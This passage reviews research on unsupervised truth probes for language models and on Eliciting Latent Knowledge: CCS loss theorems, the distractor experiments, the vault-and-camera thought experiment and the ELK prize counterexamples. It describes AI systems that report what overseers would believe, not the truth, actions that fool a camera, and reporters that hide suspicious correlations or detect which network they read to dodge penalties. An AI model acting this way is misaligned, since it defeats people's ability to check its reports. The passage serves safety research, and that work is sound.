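| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
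| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The probe averages its two estimates for a question, p̃ = ½[p(x⁺) + 1 − p(x⁻)], and the answer is "Yes" if p̃ is above 0.5.

The probes in the last two rows of the table give opposite answers but have the same loss, so training does not distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for falsehood. Burns and colleagues scored both versions on the test set and kept the more accurate one, which uses one bit of information from the labels. They also describe a way to choose without labels, using statements joined by "and". Swapping true and false would make "and" behave like "or", so the two versions can be distinguished in principle.

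Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers were 67.2% accurate after a correction for favouring one answer, and logistic regression trained on labels reached 83.7%. A probe trained on one dataset usually worked on the others, even when the answers were "Positive" and "Negative" instead of "Yes" and "No".

CCS can also stay accurate when the model's answers get worse. Placing wrongly answered questions before the prompt lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8% when applied to the encoder, the part of the network that processes the input, but fell from 81.0% to 73.5% when applied to the decoder, which produces the answer. UnifiedQA may have done worse because the prompts were unusual rather than because the answers were false, since correctly answered questions had a similar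 effect on the models.

### How many features behave like truth?

Burns has acknowledged that these results do not separate what a model believes from what a human would say, and guessed that the models of the time represented only something like the latter. A future model that knows more than people might represent both. Burns expected it to have only a few truth-like features, so researchers could find them all and then pick out the model's own belief. On questions too hard for any human, a feature for human opinion should stay near 50/50, while the feature for the model's belief should be confident.

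This would work where people recognize that they don't know the answer. But people are confident in common misconceptions, so confidence does not distinguish the two features there. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, also doubt that there would be only a few such features. Representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text, and each set of beliefs gives its own yes-or-no answers.

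### Any yes-or-no feature reaches the best loss

Farquhar and colleagues proved that the CCS loss does not favour truth over any other way of sorting the questions. Let h be any rule that assigns each question a 1 or a 0, and define a probe by p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Then:

- The consistency loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0.
- Since h is either 0 or 1, one of h and 1 − h is 0, so the confidence loss is min{h, 1 − h}² = 0.
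- The probe's answer is ½[h + 1 − (1 − h)] = h.

Neither loss can be negative, so a total of zero is the best possible, and the probe that achieves it simply reports h. For example, let h be 1 if the question begins with "Is":

| Question | Correct answer | h | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Total loss | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Is Paris in Japan? | No | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
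| Is seven a prime number? | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

This probe gets one question right, or two if we reverse it. A probe that answered all three correctly would also have a loss of zero. (A real probe's outputs never quite reach 0 or 1, so its loss can only approach zero.)

The second theorem covers imperfect probes. For any probe and any classification of the questions, another probe has exactly the same loss and produces that classification. We build it by replacing both probabilities with 1 minus their value wherever the first probe gives an answer we don't want. For example, (0.8, 0.3) becomes (0.2, 0.7), which changes the answer from "Yes" to "No". The consistency loss stays the same because the sums, 1.1 and 0.9, are equally far from 1. The original confidence loss would change, because it is low only when at least one probability is near 0. Farquhar and colleagues therefore use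 a symmetric version, the square of the smallest of p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which is 0.04 for both pairs.

A low loss is therefore no evidence that a probe has found knowledge. But the theorems prove only that the other probes exist, and a linear probe may be unable to express them. Both texts in a pair contain the same question, so a linear probe that read only whether the question begins with "Is" would give both texts the same score, which is inconsistent. To be consistent, it has to read a combination of the question and the appended answer that is high for "Yes" if the question begins with "Is" and high for "No" if it doesn't. A linear probe can't compute this combination from the two parts, for the same reason that it can't match cities to countries, so it can succeed only if the model already stores the combination.

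### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice using Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. In each setting, they trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights. They compared these probes with two standard methods that also need no labels. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the differences φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻) vary most, and k-means sorts the differences into two clusters.

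The first task was to say whether a film review was positive or negative, and all three methods did well on the ordinary prompts. The experimenters then added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the end of the other half. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. PCA and k-means sorted the prompts by the added word, and so did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy. Chinchilla must therefore store the combination of the added word and the appended answer in a form that a linear probe can read. Logistic regression trained on labels still worked, so the sentiment of the review was still present but less prominent.

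Real datasets don't contain the inserted bananas of the first experiment, so the second used an opinion instead. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and followed each review with her opinion of it, positive or negative, chosen at random. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, the result was similarly clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

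Farquhar and colleagues point out that these probes may not track anyone's opinion. If Alice calls the review positive, one text of the pair contains "positive" twice and the other contains "positive" and "negative". A probe that checks whether the two words match would predict her view perfectly without representing Alice.

In the third experiment, the task was to choose the topic of a passage from two options, with no opinion stated next to the passage. In the worked examples, Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, which she got wrong because she dislikes capitalism. On new passages about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer, though they did well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct topic.

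This rules out simple word matching, but another explanation is possible. The prompt ended with "Alice says" followed by one of the two choices. When the topic was a company, the true completion was Alice's wrong answer, so a probe that picked it may have been correctly judging a statement about Alice. The experiment is still a problem for anyone using CCS, because nothing in the training distinguished probes that tracked Alice's answer from probes that tracked the correct answer about the passage.

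The wording of the prompt can affect a probe's accuracy even without a distracting character. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, the probes were more accurate when the prompt included an instruction to interpret each question literally. Farquhar and colleagues argue that this should not happen if the methods detect knowledge. But an instruction can also change what a model computes, so this evidence is weaker than the other results.

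### What the consistency loss contributes

In the original experiments of Burns and colleagues, PCA was 70.1% accurate without using the consistency loss, compared with 71.2% for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues also found that the two methods gave the same answers more often than their accuracies would predict. The contrast pairs seem to account for most of both methods' performance.

PCA is not blind to consistency, though. Let a and b be the scores that a direction gives to the two normalised texts in a pair. Both average zero, so the variance that PCA maximises is

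E[(a − b)²] = E[a²] + E[b²] − 2E[ab].

The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term helps when the two scores have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. A prominent feature that reverses between the two texts meets both conditions, whether or not it represents truth.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed each loss in turn on Llama-2-7B and averaged the accuracies over 30 starting points.

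| Dataset | Both losses | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| City sentences | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Spanish translations | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
| Film reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

The consistency loss, which gives the method its name, matters less than the confidence loss. A probe can satisfy it with a direction along which the activations barely vary, so that every probability is close to 0.5. The confidence loss pushes the probe towards directions with high variance, which PCA also finds. Schouten and Bloem propose judging consistency relative to variance, so that the sum a + b should be small compared with the scores themselves. This turns the search into an eigenvalue problem with an exact solution, which does not depend on the starting point and is about as accurate as CCS. It is a better way to find a feature that reverses within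 each pair, but it does not distinguish knowledge from other features that reverse, such as the banana combination.

### Probes with random weights

*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) reports that linear probes with random weights averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. This is partly due to the choice of sign. Reversing a probe that is right 25% of the time makes it right 75% of the time, so no probe can score below 50%. Also, if truth accounts for much of the difference between the two texts in a pair, most random directions partly track truth. A method like CCS should therefore be compared with a random probe whose sign is chosen the same way, rather than with a coin flip. Burns replied that going from 75% to 95% accuracy still cuts the errors to a fifth.

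Roger also trained CCS repeatedly, requiring each new probe to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones. After 20 rounds, accuracy had dropped only slightly. On UnifiedQA, the first probe was 92% accurate and the second 91%. The 20 probes may all have been imperfect readings of one variable, because both CCS and supervised probes fell to chance accuracy when Roger removed the single direction between the average true and average false activations. Burns noted that the probes would be equivalent for practical purposes if they sorted statements the same way. If they instead read 20 different features, finding the model's belief by listing the candidates would be much harder than Burns had hoped.

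The probes were often inconsistent on new questions. A probe that always outputs 0.4 has a CCS loss of 0.2, and some trained probes had a higher loss on the test set, for example because they assigned high probability to both answers to a question. Their average p̃ still tended to fall on the correct side of 0.5. High accuracy therefore does not show that a probe has found something that obeys the logical rule it was trained on.

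### Later attempts

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove distracting features by sorting the contrast pairs into clusters and normalising each cluster separately. If every text in a cluster ends in "Banana", subtracting the cluster's averages removes the effect of the word. This should help with features that divide the questions into visible groups, but it is less promising for a person's opinions, because the person may answer "Yes" to some questions and "No" to others within every cluster.

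Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, built unsupervised probes by applying PCA to contrast pairs in which a model compares two texts, such as two summaries of an article. They assumed that the model's knowledge is usually the most prominent feature left after normalisation. For all but one of the models tested, the probes agreed with human judgments more closely than the models' own answers did. But human ratings also serve as the correct answers in these comparisons, so a probe that predicted what raters like would get the best score. The results show that the probes are useful judges, but can't show whether they read the model's knowledge or its prediction of human opinion.

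*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches for a set of labels for the whole dataset instead of training a probe. The labels should be logically consistent, and each should be easy for the model to predict from the others. The method fails when the intended concept is not salient to the model. In one test of choosing the better of two poems, the correct answer was always the one that mentioned the sun, and the method did no better than chance.

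A more informative test was to predict the gender of blog authors, which pretrained models can do much better than people. Prompting the models with human guesses as labels did not draw out their full ability. A method that recovered only human opinion would also fall short, so tasks like this can distinguish it from a method that recovers what the model knows.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account of such methods. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of all the model's answers, and shows that maximising it is the same as minimising the answers' description length under a code supplied by the pretrained model. The most coherent answers are not guaranteed to be true, because a model trained on human text may need very few bits to encode a familiar human point of view.

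Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest recent test in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. On Llama 3.1, they compared CCS, PCA, random probes, several prompting methods, and a probe trained on an easy task (comparing numbers) and applied to harder ones. They built datasets with three problems that standard benchmarks mostly avoid.

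In the first group, another feature is more prominent than truth. One set contains political statements whose accuracy is uncorrelated with their political leaning. Most methods sorted the statements by leaning even when the prompt was about accuracy. On mathematics problems, they did worse when the prompt included a statement that someone agreed with a randomly chosen solution.

The second problem is imbalance. In one set, the task is to spot malicious computer commands after training on examples of which 50%, 99% or 100% are safe. The imbalanced versions are hard for CCS and PCA because of the normalisation step. Suppose truth adds t·g to the activation for "Yes" and −t·g to the one for "No", where t is +1 if "Yes" is correct and −1 if it isn't. Subtracting each answer's average leaves (t − m)·g and −(t − m)·g, where m is the average of t. If "No" is always correct, then t = m = −1 and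 the truth signal vanishes. If "No" is correct 99% of the time, the variance of t is 1 − 0.98², or about 0.04, compared with 1 in a balanced set, so almost any other feature could be more prominent.

The third problem is that some questions have no factual answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics with statements of political values. A good method should score the political statements near the middle.

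None of the methods did reliably well on any of the three problems. Combining several unsupervised predictors, or mixing unsupervised training with labels from the easy task, helped only partly. Canavan and colleagues chose the sign that gave the higher AUROC for the fully unsupervised probes, as in the original work, so even these scores depend on one bit of information from the labels.

### A coherent viewpoint passes too

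A consistency test can rule out a probe that marks both "Yes" and "No" as correct answers to the same question, because those outputs don't match any coherent set of beliefs, whoever holds them. People contradict themselves, so a test with enough logical rules might also rule out a probe that accurately copied one person's answers.

But no list of logical rules can reject a viewpoint that is coherent and wrong. Someone who believes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon will say "No" when asked whether the Wall is invisible from there, and will accept "The Wall is visible from the Moon and Paris is in France". The rules constrain how answers relate to one another, but they do not determine which coherent set of answers describes the world. Consistency penalties on a trained reporter have the same limit. If h is what a well-informed person would answer, the first theorem gives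 a probe for h with zero loss, and a probe for the truth can do no better.

Consistency therefore cannot distinguish between the two. Telling them apart requires questions that people get wrong but whose answers researchers can check another way, as they could with the gender of the blog authors.

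## A reporter that answers as a human would, and why the diagnostics can pass it

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described the difficulty of separating a model's knowledge from human opinion a year before Burns and colleagues proposed CCS. Its goal was to train a model to report what it knows even when people cannot check the answer. Researchers now call this problem ELK, after the title.

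### The vault and the camera

Their example is a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery while the owner watches through a camera. Part of the system is a predictor, a network that takes the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system considers many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video looks best to people.

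Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they can judge only the video. Suppose one sequence lets a thief place a screen showing the diamond on its pedestal in front of the camera, and then take the real diamond. The predicted video would still show the diamond in place. But the predictor could hardly have predicted that video correctly without representing the screen in some form, so the information the owner needs is somewhere in its activations. Adding cameras would help only until the system found a sequence that fooled them too.

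Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" A truth probe is a very small reporter that answers one kind of question. To train the reporter, people label cases they fully understand, such as ones where a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope it will still answer correctly when the tampering is too clever for them to notice.

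### Two reporters with the same training loss

This training could produce either of two reporters. Christiano and colleagues describe them precisely by assuming that the predictor and the people each reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's variables might record what is at every point in space, while a person's variables might record only whether the diamond is in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country.

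The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the human's. It finds the points that contain the diamond and checks whether they lie inside the vault. The human simulator takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, works out what a person who saw them would conclude, and reports that.

Christiano had written the difference as two maps in an earlier post, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* (2021). Let s′ be a state of the world as the predictor represents it, and s a state as a person represents it. Let O′(s′) and O(s) be the videos that these states would produce. The direct translator uses a map c that takes s′ to the state s describing the same situation in human terms. The human simulator uses

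c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′)),

the probabilities that a person would give to each state after seeing the video. Everything that does not affect the video drops out of c*.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it openly | An empty pedestal | No | No |
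| A thief takes it behind a screen that later rips | The diamond, then the ripped screen | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect screen | The diamond | No | Yes |

People can label the first three cases correctly, and on those the two reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss. The reporters differ only in the last case, where people would get the label wrong. Jayabahu studied the same complete agreement between labels, but with a prescribed answer instead of a person's conclusion.

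Better-informed people can extend the training data, but a reporter that simulates a better-informed person can still fit it. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws, and a person operates the vault to fool other people. The operator exploits flaw 9 and labels the result correctly. An observer who thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 notices nothing, so a reporter that imitates the observer gets the label wrong. A reporter that checks all hundred flaws, as a very thorough person might, gets every label right but still misses an attack based on physics that nobody knows.

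AI assistants could extend this limit by teaching people more, but Christiano and colleagues argue that explaining everything the predictor has learned might take far more computation than training it. The "human" in "human simulator" is therefore best understood as whatever process produces the labels, including any help people receive.

### What mistakes in the labels cost

If people make mistakes, the simulator scores higher than the direct translator instead of tying with it, because it reproduces the mistakes while the direct translator loses points for giving the right answer. We can measure this difference in bits using description length.

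Suppose people label 1,000 cases and get 3% of them wrong. A perfect translator agrees with 970 labels, and the best it can do is to give each of its answers a probability of 0.97. A label that agrees with it then costs −log₂ 0.97, or 0.044 bits, and one that disagrees costs −log₂ 0.03, or 5.06 bits. The total is

970 × 0.044 + 30 × 5.06 ≈ 194 bits.

If a simulator predicts every label, including the mistakes, encoding the labels takes almost no additional bits. If the two reporters take the same number of bits to specify, the simulator's code is 194 bits shorter.

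The direct translator can score better only if it takes fewer bits to specify, and the difference it needs grows with the amount of data. A 100-bit advantage is used up after about 515 labels if 3% of them are wrong, or after about 8,800 if 0.1% are wrong.

Only predictable mistakes have this effect, because the simulator cannot predict random slips either. If 20 of the 30 mistakes follow from a common misconception and the other 10 are random, the simulator needs about 81 bits to encode the random ones, and its advantage falls to about 114 bits.

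Christiano and colleagues consider mistakes in the labels the easier part of the problem to handle. They would penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another is clearly better. They would also use AI critics to point out possible errors, and would recheck or discard the few labels with an unusually large influence on the reporter. They concentrate on finding another way to choose between the two reporters, because both would fit even perfect labels equally well.

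### Two ways to simulate a person

A reporter can arrive at the human answer in two ways. A *computing simulator* takes the evidence from the activations and does the human reasoning itself. A *reading simulator* looks up an estimate of what people would conclude, which the activations already contain. Likewise, a probe can score highly because it worked out the answer or because it read a stored variable that happened to match the labels.

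Christiano and colleagues mostly analyse the computing simulator. They acknowledge that a predictor needs a good model of people anyway and that a reporter could easily reuse it, but they leave this possibility to an appendix because a reporter that could not reuse that model might still build its own.

For truth probes on language models, the reading simulator is a greater concern than the computing simulator. This is an inference from the definitions, not an experimental result. A linear probe can only add up what is already in the activation, so it has little room to simulate human reasoning. But it can read a stored estimate of human opinion as easily as a stored truth value, and storing such an estimate would help a model trained to predict what people write. Researchers usually recommend keeping the probe small, which hinders the computing simulator but not the reading simulator.

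A probe could still compute the human's answer itself if the human's reasoning is simple enough. Someone who sees a diamond on camera will usually conclude that it is there. The predictor has to represent whether the video will show a diamond, so a linear probe could give that person's answer by reading that single feature.

### What each diagnostic would return

We can compare the diagnostics on questions that people answer correctly, which researchers normally use for training and testing. The results below also follow from the definitions.

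| Diagnostic | Computing simulator | Reading simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Random control labels | Probably low selectivity, because a reporter this large can also memorise | The same selectivity as a truth probe |
| Description length | Long if the reporter starts from random weights, but possibly short if it starts as a language model | Short, and shorter than for truth if the labels contain predictable mistakes |
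| Text-only baseline | A strong baseline with the same evidence should match it | Beats simple baselines |
| Removing what the reporter reads | The model's output changes, because the output depends on the same evidence | The output changes if the model uses its estimate of human opinion |
| Consistency | Passes if the simulated person is consistent | Passes if the stored opinions are consistent |

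Selectivity, the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real labels and its accuracy on control labels, cannot distinguish truth from human opinion when both give the same labels. Low selectivity would be a reason to suspect that a large reporter has learned the task itself, but a direct translator of the same size could score just as low.

**Description length.** A probe that starts from random weights would have to learn human reasoning from the labels, which would make its code long. A reporter that starts as a copy of a language model already contains a lot of human reasoning, and the online code does not count the information in the starting weights. A computing simulator that starts this way could therefore have a short code. For the reading simulator, the result depends on whether truth or human opinion is easier to read, and on how many mistakes the labels contain.

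**Text-only baselines.** A computing simulator needs only the evidence available to people, so an ordinary language model given the same evidence should do equally well when asked what a person would conclude. In the vault, that evidence includes the predicted video, so the baseline needs the predictor's output as well as its input. But a tie would not prove that the reporter is a simulator, because a direct translator would also tie with this baseline on questions that people can answer. A reading simulator would easily beat a baseline that only counts words, because it reads a judgement that the model took many layers to compute.

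Interventions on a model's answers cannot distinguish truth from human opinion where the two agree, but models that also predict events allow a more specific causal test. Suppose there is a scale under the pedestal. Changing a variable for "the diamond is there" should change the predicted weight, while changing one for "people think the diamond is there" should affect only whether the model predicts that the guards raise the alarm.

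Christiano and colleagues mention a similar check. Someone searching the predictor by hand might find a neuron that represents whether a human thinks there is a diamond, and could perhaps rule it out by studying its connections to other neurons. They expect this to be much harder when a human concept corresponds to a complicated function of many activations. The scale test also requires the diamond to have an effect that we can predict and that does not depend on anyone's opinion.

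A reporter that simulates a careful person passes the consistency rule for "Yes" and "No". Stricter rules, which compare answers across many situations, are more promising.

### Penalties that should favour the translator

Because the labels cannot distinguish the direct translator from the simulator, Christiano and colleagues looked for a penalty to add to the training loss that would be lower for the direct translator. They wanted one that works however the predictor represents the world, so they rejected a penalty if they could describe a plausible case where it fails. They considered five penalties, most of which resemble one of the diagnostics.

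One proposal penalises the reporter for relying on variables that the predictor computes late. The penalty counts the computation needed to produce the activations that the reporter reads, plus the reporter's own computation. The human simulator needs the finished video, which comes last, while the direct translator could stop as soon as the predictor has computed the diamond's location. The penalty resembles choosing an earlier layer for a probe, which helped in Jayabahu's game.

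Reading from an early layer does not guarantee that a reporter isn't simulating a human, because the predictor can determine what people will believe before it determines what is true. Suppose a robber first tampers with the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the predictor has computed that the tampering is perfect, it can determine that people will think the diamond is safe, even though it has not yet determined whether the robber will take it. A reporter that answers "yes" as soon as either the diamond's safety or people's belief in it is certain can therefore stop earlier than an honest one.

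Another penalty applies to reporters that work with many different predictors. A translator works with only one predictor and gives nonsense with any other, while a simulator needs only the video and works with any predictor that supplies it. A text-only baseline similarly tests whether the reporter needs this particular model. A simulator can avoid the penalty by checking whether it is connected to the expected predictor and giving nonsense if it is not. This check is easy to add if the predictor is simple to describe.

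Unlike the rule for "Yes" and "No", the penalty for inconsistency compares the reporter's answers across many inputs. Suppose some action sequences repeatedly access one location in memory. People see nothing important in this, but the predictor has learned that it corrupts the camera 49% of the time. The vault also has a 1% chance of really stopping the robber. The predictor therefore predicts that the diamond will look safe in about 50% of these cases.

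People think tampering and a successful defence each have a 1% chance. When the diamond looks safe, they consider the two explanations equally likely and rarely believe both, since either would explain the video.

| Probability reported when the sequence accesses that location | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Someone tampered with the camera | 49% | 25% |
| The diamond is really safe | 1% | 25% |
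| Both | 0.5% | 0.5% or less |
| Both, if the two were independent | 0.5% | 6% |

The simulator's answers look reasonable in each case, but together they imply that tampering and safety almost never coincide, though there is no physical reason for this. Penalising such correlations would favour the direct translator.

A more elaborate simulator could look for suspicious correlations and adjust its answers to hide them. This requires identifying where people's expectations are wrong, which might mean running the predictor many times. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the simulator could instead use a smaller model that is better than the human one but needs much less compute than the predictor. They describe their argument as far from conclusive and think that some consistency check might still give the direct translator a large advantage.

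Several of these counterexamples need a reporter that can do things a linear probe cannot, such as verify which network it is reading or plan its answers to avoid suspicion. But a reading simulator needs neither ability if the predictor stores a suitable estimate of human opinion.

### When limits on the reporter exclude the translator

The remaining two penalties, on complexity and on computation, are the most similar to probe researchers' existing preference for small probes and short codes. The argument for them is that the simulator has to contain a whole model of human thinking, while the direct translator only has to find each human concept in the predictor.

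The simulator needs the same resources however large the predictor becomes, because those resources depend on how people think. The direct translator needs more resources the more the predictor's concepts differ from ours, and that need can keep growing. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules about their neighbours. In their version, the predictor tracks every cell. People see only the number of living cells in large blocks of the grid, and think in terms of objects, such as a five-cell pattern that moves diagonally.

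To report whether an object is in a certain place, the direct translator has to recognise the object's exact pattern of cells, which can take up to 10,000 bits to specify in a square of 100 by 100 cells. The simulator needs only the human rules for objects, such as "moves diagonally at speed 1", which may be no longer for a large object than for a small one. If the objects are large enough, the direct translator takes more bits to describe than the simulator, and it takes more time to run because it has to check every cell.

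A limit on computation is more likely to work than a limit on size, because the direct translator can reuse the predictor's inference, which is most of what is needed, while a computing simulator has to do its own. This helps only if the training questions require difficult inference from people. If the questions are easy, the simulator needs little computation, and searching a predictor with 10¹³ variables for the right ones could take more. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a clever set of questions would give the translator a lasting advantage.

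Limiting the complexity of a truth probe can exclude the probe that reads the model's own conclusion and leave one that reads human opinion. Suppose a model stores human opinion along one direction, but its own conclusion only in a complicated combination of many features. The best linear probe on ordinary questions would then read human opinion, with perfect accuracy, high selectivity and a short code. A researcher who took these results as evidence that the model stores the truth in a simple form would be wrong, because the model's own conclusion is stored in the complicated form.

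A larger probe could find a conclusion of the model's that a smaller one might miss, but it would also have more capacity to work out a human's answer itself. No probe size protects against both problems, so it would be sensible to train probes of several sizes and look at the unlabelled cases where their answers differ.

### What the prize competition found

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, which published the report, offered prizes for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* lists 197 proposals, of which 32 won prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and another 24 received $1,000 each, totalling $274,000. A proposal could win by overcoming all the counterexamples published so far, and the judges had a new counterexample to each of the main ideas.

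| Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that help a second AI, for example to guess the predictor's activations | The reporter can encode information in its answers to questions that people cannot check |
| Penalise answers that change abruptly when the activations change slightly | The predictor may store sentences, where adding "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning |
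| Penalise the reporter for reading many activations | Fewer activations may be enough to determine what people will believe than what is true |
| Compress the activations until nobody could reconstruct the video from them | The most efficient compression may keep only what a person would conclude |
| Use the reporter to change one fact in the activations, rerun the predictor, and check whether the other answers still make sense | The change may only leave a coded instruction, which the reporter follows by describing what people would expect |
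| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors, keeping each change small | A stronger predictor may add a new way of representing the world, for which simulating people is cheaper than translating |

The proposal about abrupt changes came from an observation about the screen. In a hypothetical series of ten thefts, the screen goes up faster each time, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames of the video. The diamond is gone in all ten. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers throughout, while the human simulator answers "gone" nine times and then "safe". To use this difference, we have to know which situations are close to each other, and we may not be able to learn that from distances between activations.

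The proposal to change one fact is closest to the causal tests on truth probes. Its counterexample again needs a sophisticated reporter, since a linear probe cannot decode an instruction. With a linear probe, the more likely failure is that the change affects what the model expects people to believe, and the other answers then change in ways that seem sensible to them.

Some contestants suggested training many reporters and trusting the answers they agree on. The Alignment Research Center replies that this helps only if some of the reporters are direct translators. If training tends to produce simulators, most reporters will be simulators and will agree with one another.

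### How likely is the worst case?

This kind of counterexample shows only that a method could fail. One reason for optimism is the idea of natural abstractions, which is that the world itself makes certain concepts useful, so any good predictor will learn roughly the ones people use. If this is right, the direct translator would stay simple even for a very capable model.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give this idea a mathematical form. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about an environment but explain them with different internal variables. They give conditions under which one agent can be sure that its variables can be faithfully expressed in terms of the other's, and show that no more general conditions guarantee this without further assumptions. This result doesn't settle whether human concepts and trained networks meet the conditions. *My AI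 Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* takes the optimistic side, but still assigns a probability of about 10% to 20% to the opposing view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI.

Natural abstractions would make it likely that a small probe for truth exists. But "what people think happened to the diamond" is a human concept too, so it should be just as easy to find in the model, and the labels would still fit both concepts.

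*Some thoughts on human abstractions* recounts Burns's argument that choosing between features that all fit the ordinary labels would take very little extra information. Suppose a model has 1,000 such features. If they split evenly on a yes-or-no question, its answer eliminates half of them, so ten well-chosen questions could be enough to leave one. Burns's examples were questions beyond human ability, such as whether the Riemann hypothesis, unproved at the time, is true.

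This is a good argument that truth is easy to specify, though using it still requires known answers to questions that people get wrong. Most mathematicians expect the Riemann hypothesis to be true, so learning that it is true would not be enough to rule out a feature that represents expert opinion.

The other main reason for optimism is that honesty may extend from easy questions to hard ones. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021), Christiano reports that many of the optimistic machine-learning researchers he had spoken to expected this, at least for sufficiently capable models. If a model already represents what happened, reporting it may be the simplest way to answer questions. Christiano has doubts because the simulator has two advantages. It reproduces predictable mistakes in the labels, and it can reuse the predictions about people that the model makes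 anyway.

Probes sometimes generalise impressively, as von Klinski and colleagues' new probe did with personas. But people knew the right answers in those tests, so a probe for what a well-informed person would say would have done equally well. The tests are evidence that a probe's output can be unaffected by a persona, but they don't establish whether it would differ from what the people who wrote its labels would say.

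Christiano put the chance that a solution to the worst case exists at perhaps 50%. If a powerful AI arrived before anyone had found a solution, Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and treat an action as suspicious if even one reporter reported tampering. They reason that a reporter that fails on hard cases will most likely give the answer people would give, so an unexpected warning deserves attention. However, if every reporter relies on the same stored estimate of human opinion, none of them will give a warning.

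## Experiments in which truth and an imitated error come apart

To tell a probe for truth from a probe for human opinion, we need test questions on which truth and opinion differ. The experimenter and the model must both know the answer, while some fallible judge gets it wrong. We train the probe only on questions that the judge gets right, so the labels match both the truth and the judge's opinion. The probe's outputs on the test questions then show which of the two it learned.

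If the judge were humanity as a whole, nobody could score the probe. Researchers can instead have people who know less than the model supply the labels and experts who know more check the results, or they can invent a judge. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained the name Bob. In one of their datasets, the question is whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere, and Bob's answer is yes whenever the city is in the Eastern Hemisphere.

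| City | Alice's answer (correct) | Bob's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | Yes | Yes |
| Buenos Aires | No | No |
| New York | Yes | No |
| Sydney | No | Yes |

A probe trained only on cities like Tokyo and Buenos Aires could learn either latitude or longitude. Its answers for New York and Sydney would show which one it learned.

### Alice's probes on Bob's prompts

Mallen and colleagues built twelve datasets, each with its own error. In one, Bob accepts a book's named author if the first name is right, and in another he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They fine-tuned eight base models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters on each dataset separately, which gave 96 "quirky" models.

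They then trained linear probes on Alice's prompts, with the correct answers as labels, and applied them to Bob's. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could track either, as on Jayabahu's ally trials. The correct answer could still be decoded from Bob's prompts. At the final layer, probes trained on hard questions with correct labels had an AUROC of 0.862 on Bob's prompts and 0.867 on Alice's.

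To score a probe, they measured the share of a performance gap that it recovers:

share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The ceiling is the AUROC of a final-layer probe trained with correct labels on Alice's prompts. The floor is the AUROC, measured against the truth, of a final-layer probe trained to predict Bob's answers in Bob's prompts. A share of 0 means the probe predicts the truth no better than Bob's answers do, and a share of 1 means it does as well as a probe on a model that is answering correctly.

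The table gives the average share across datasets and models. "Easy" and "hard" refer to the easiest and hardest quarter of each dataset.

| Probe | Alice to Bob | Easy Alice to hard Bob | All prompts to hard Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.89 | 0.75 | |
| Difference of averages on contrast pairs | 0.85 | 0.72 | |
| Logistic regression | 0.81 | 0.68 | |
| Difference of averages | 0.76 | 0.69 | |
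| CCS | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| PCA on contrast pairs | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
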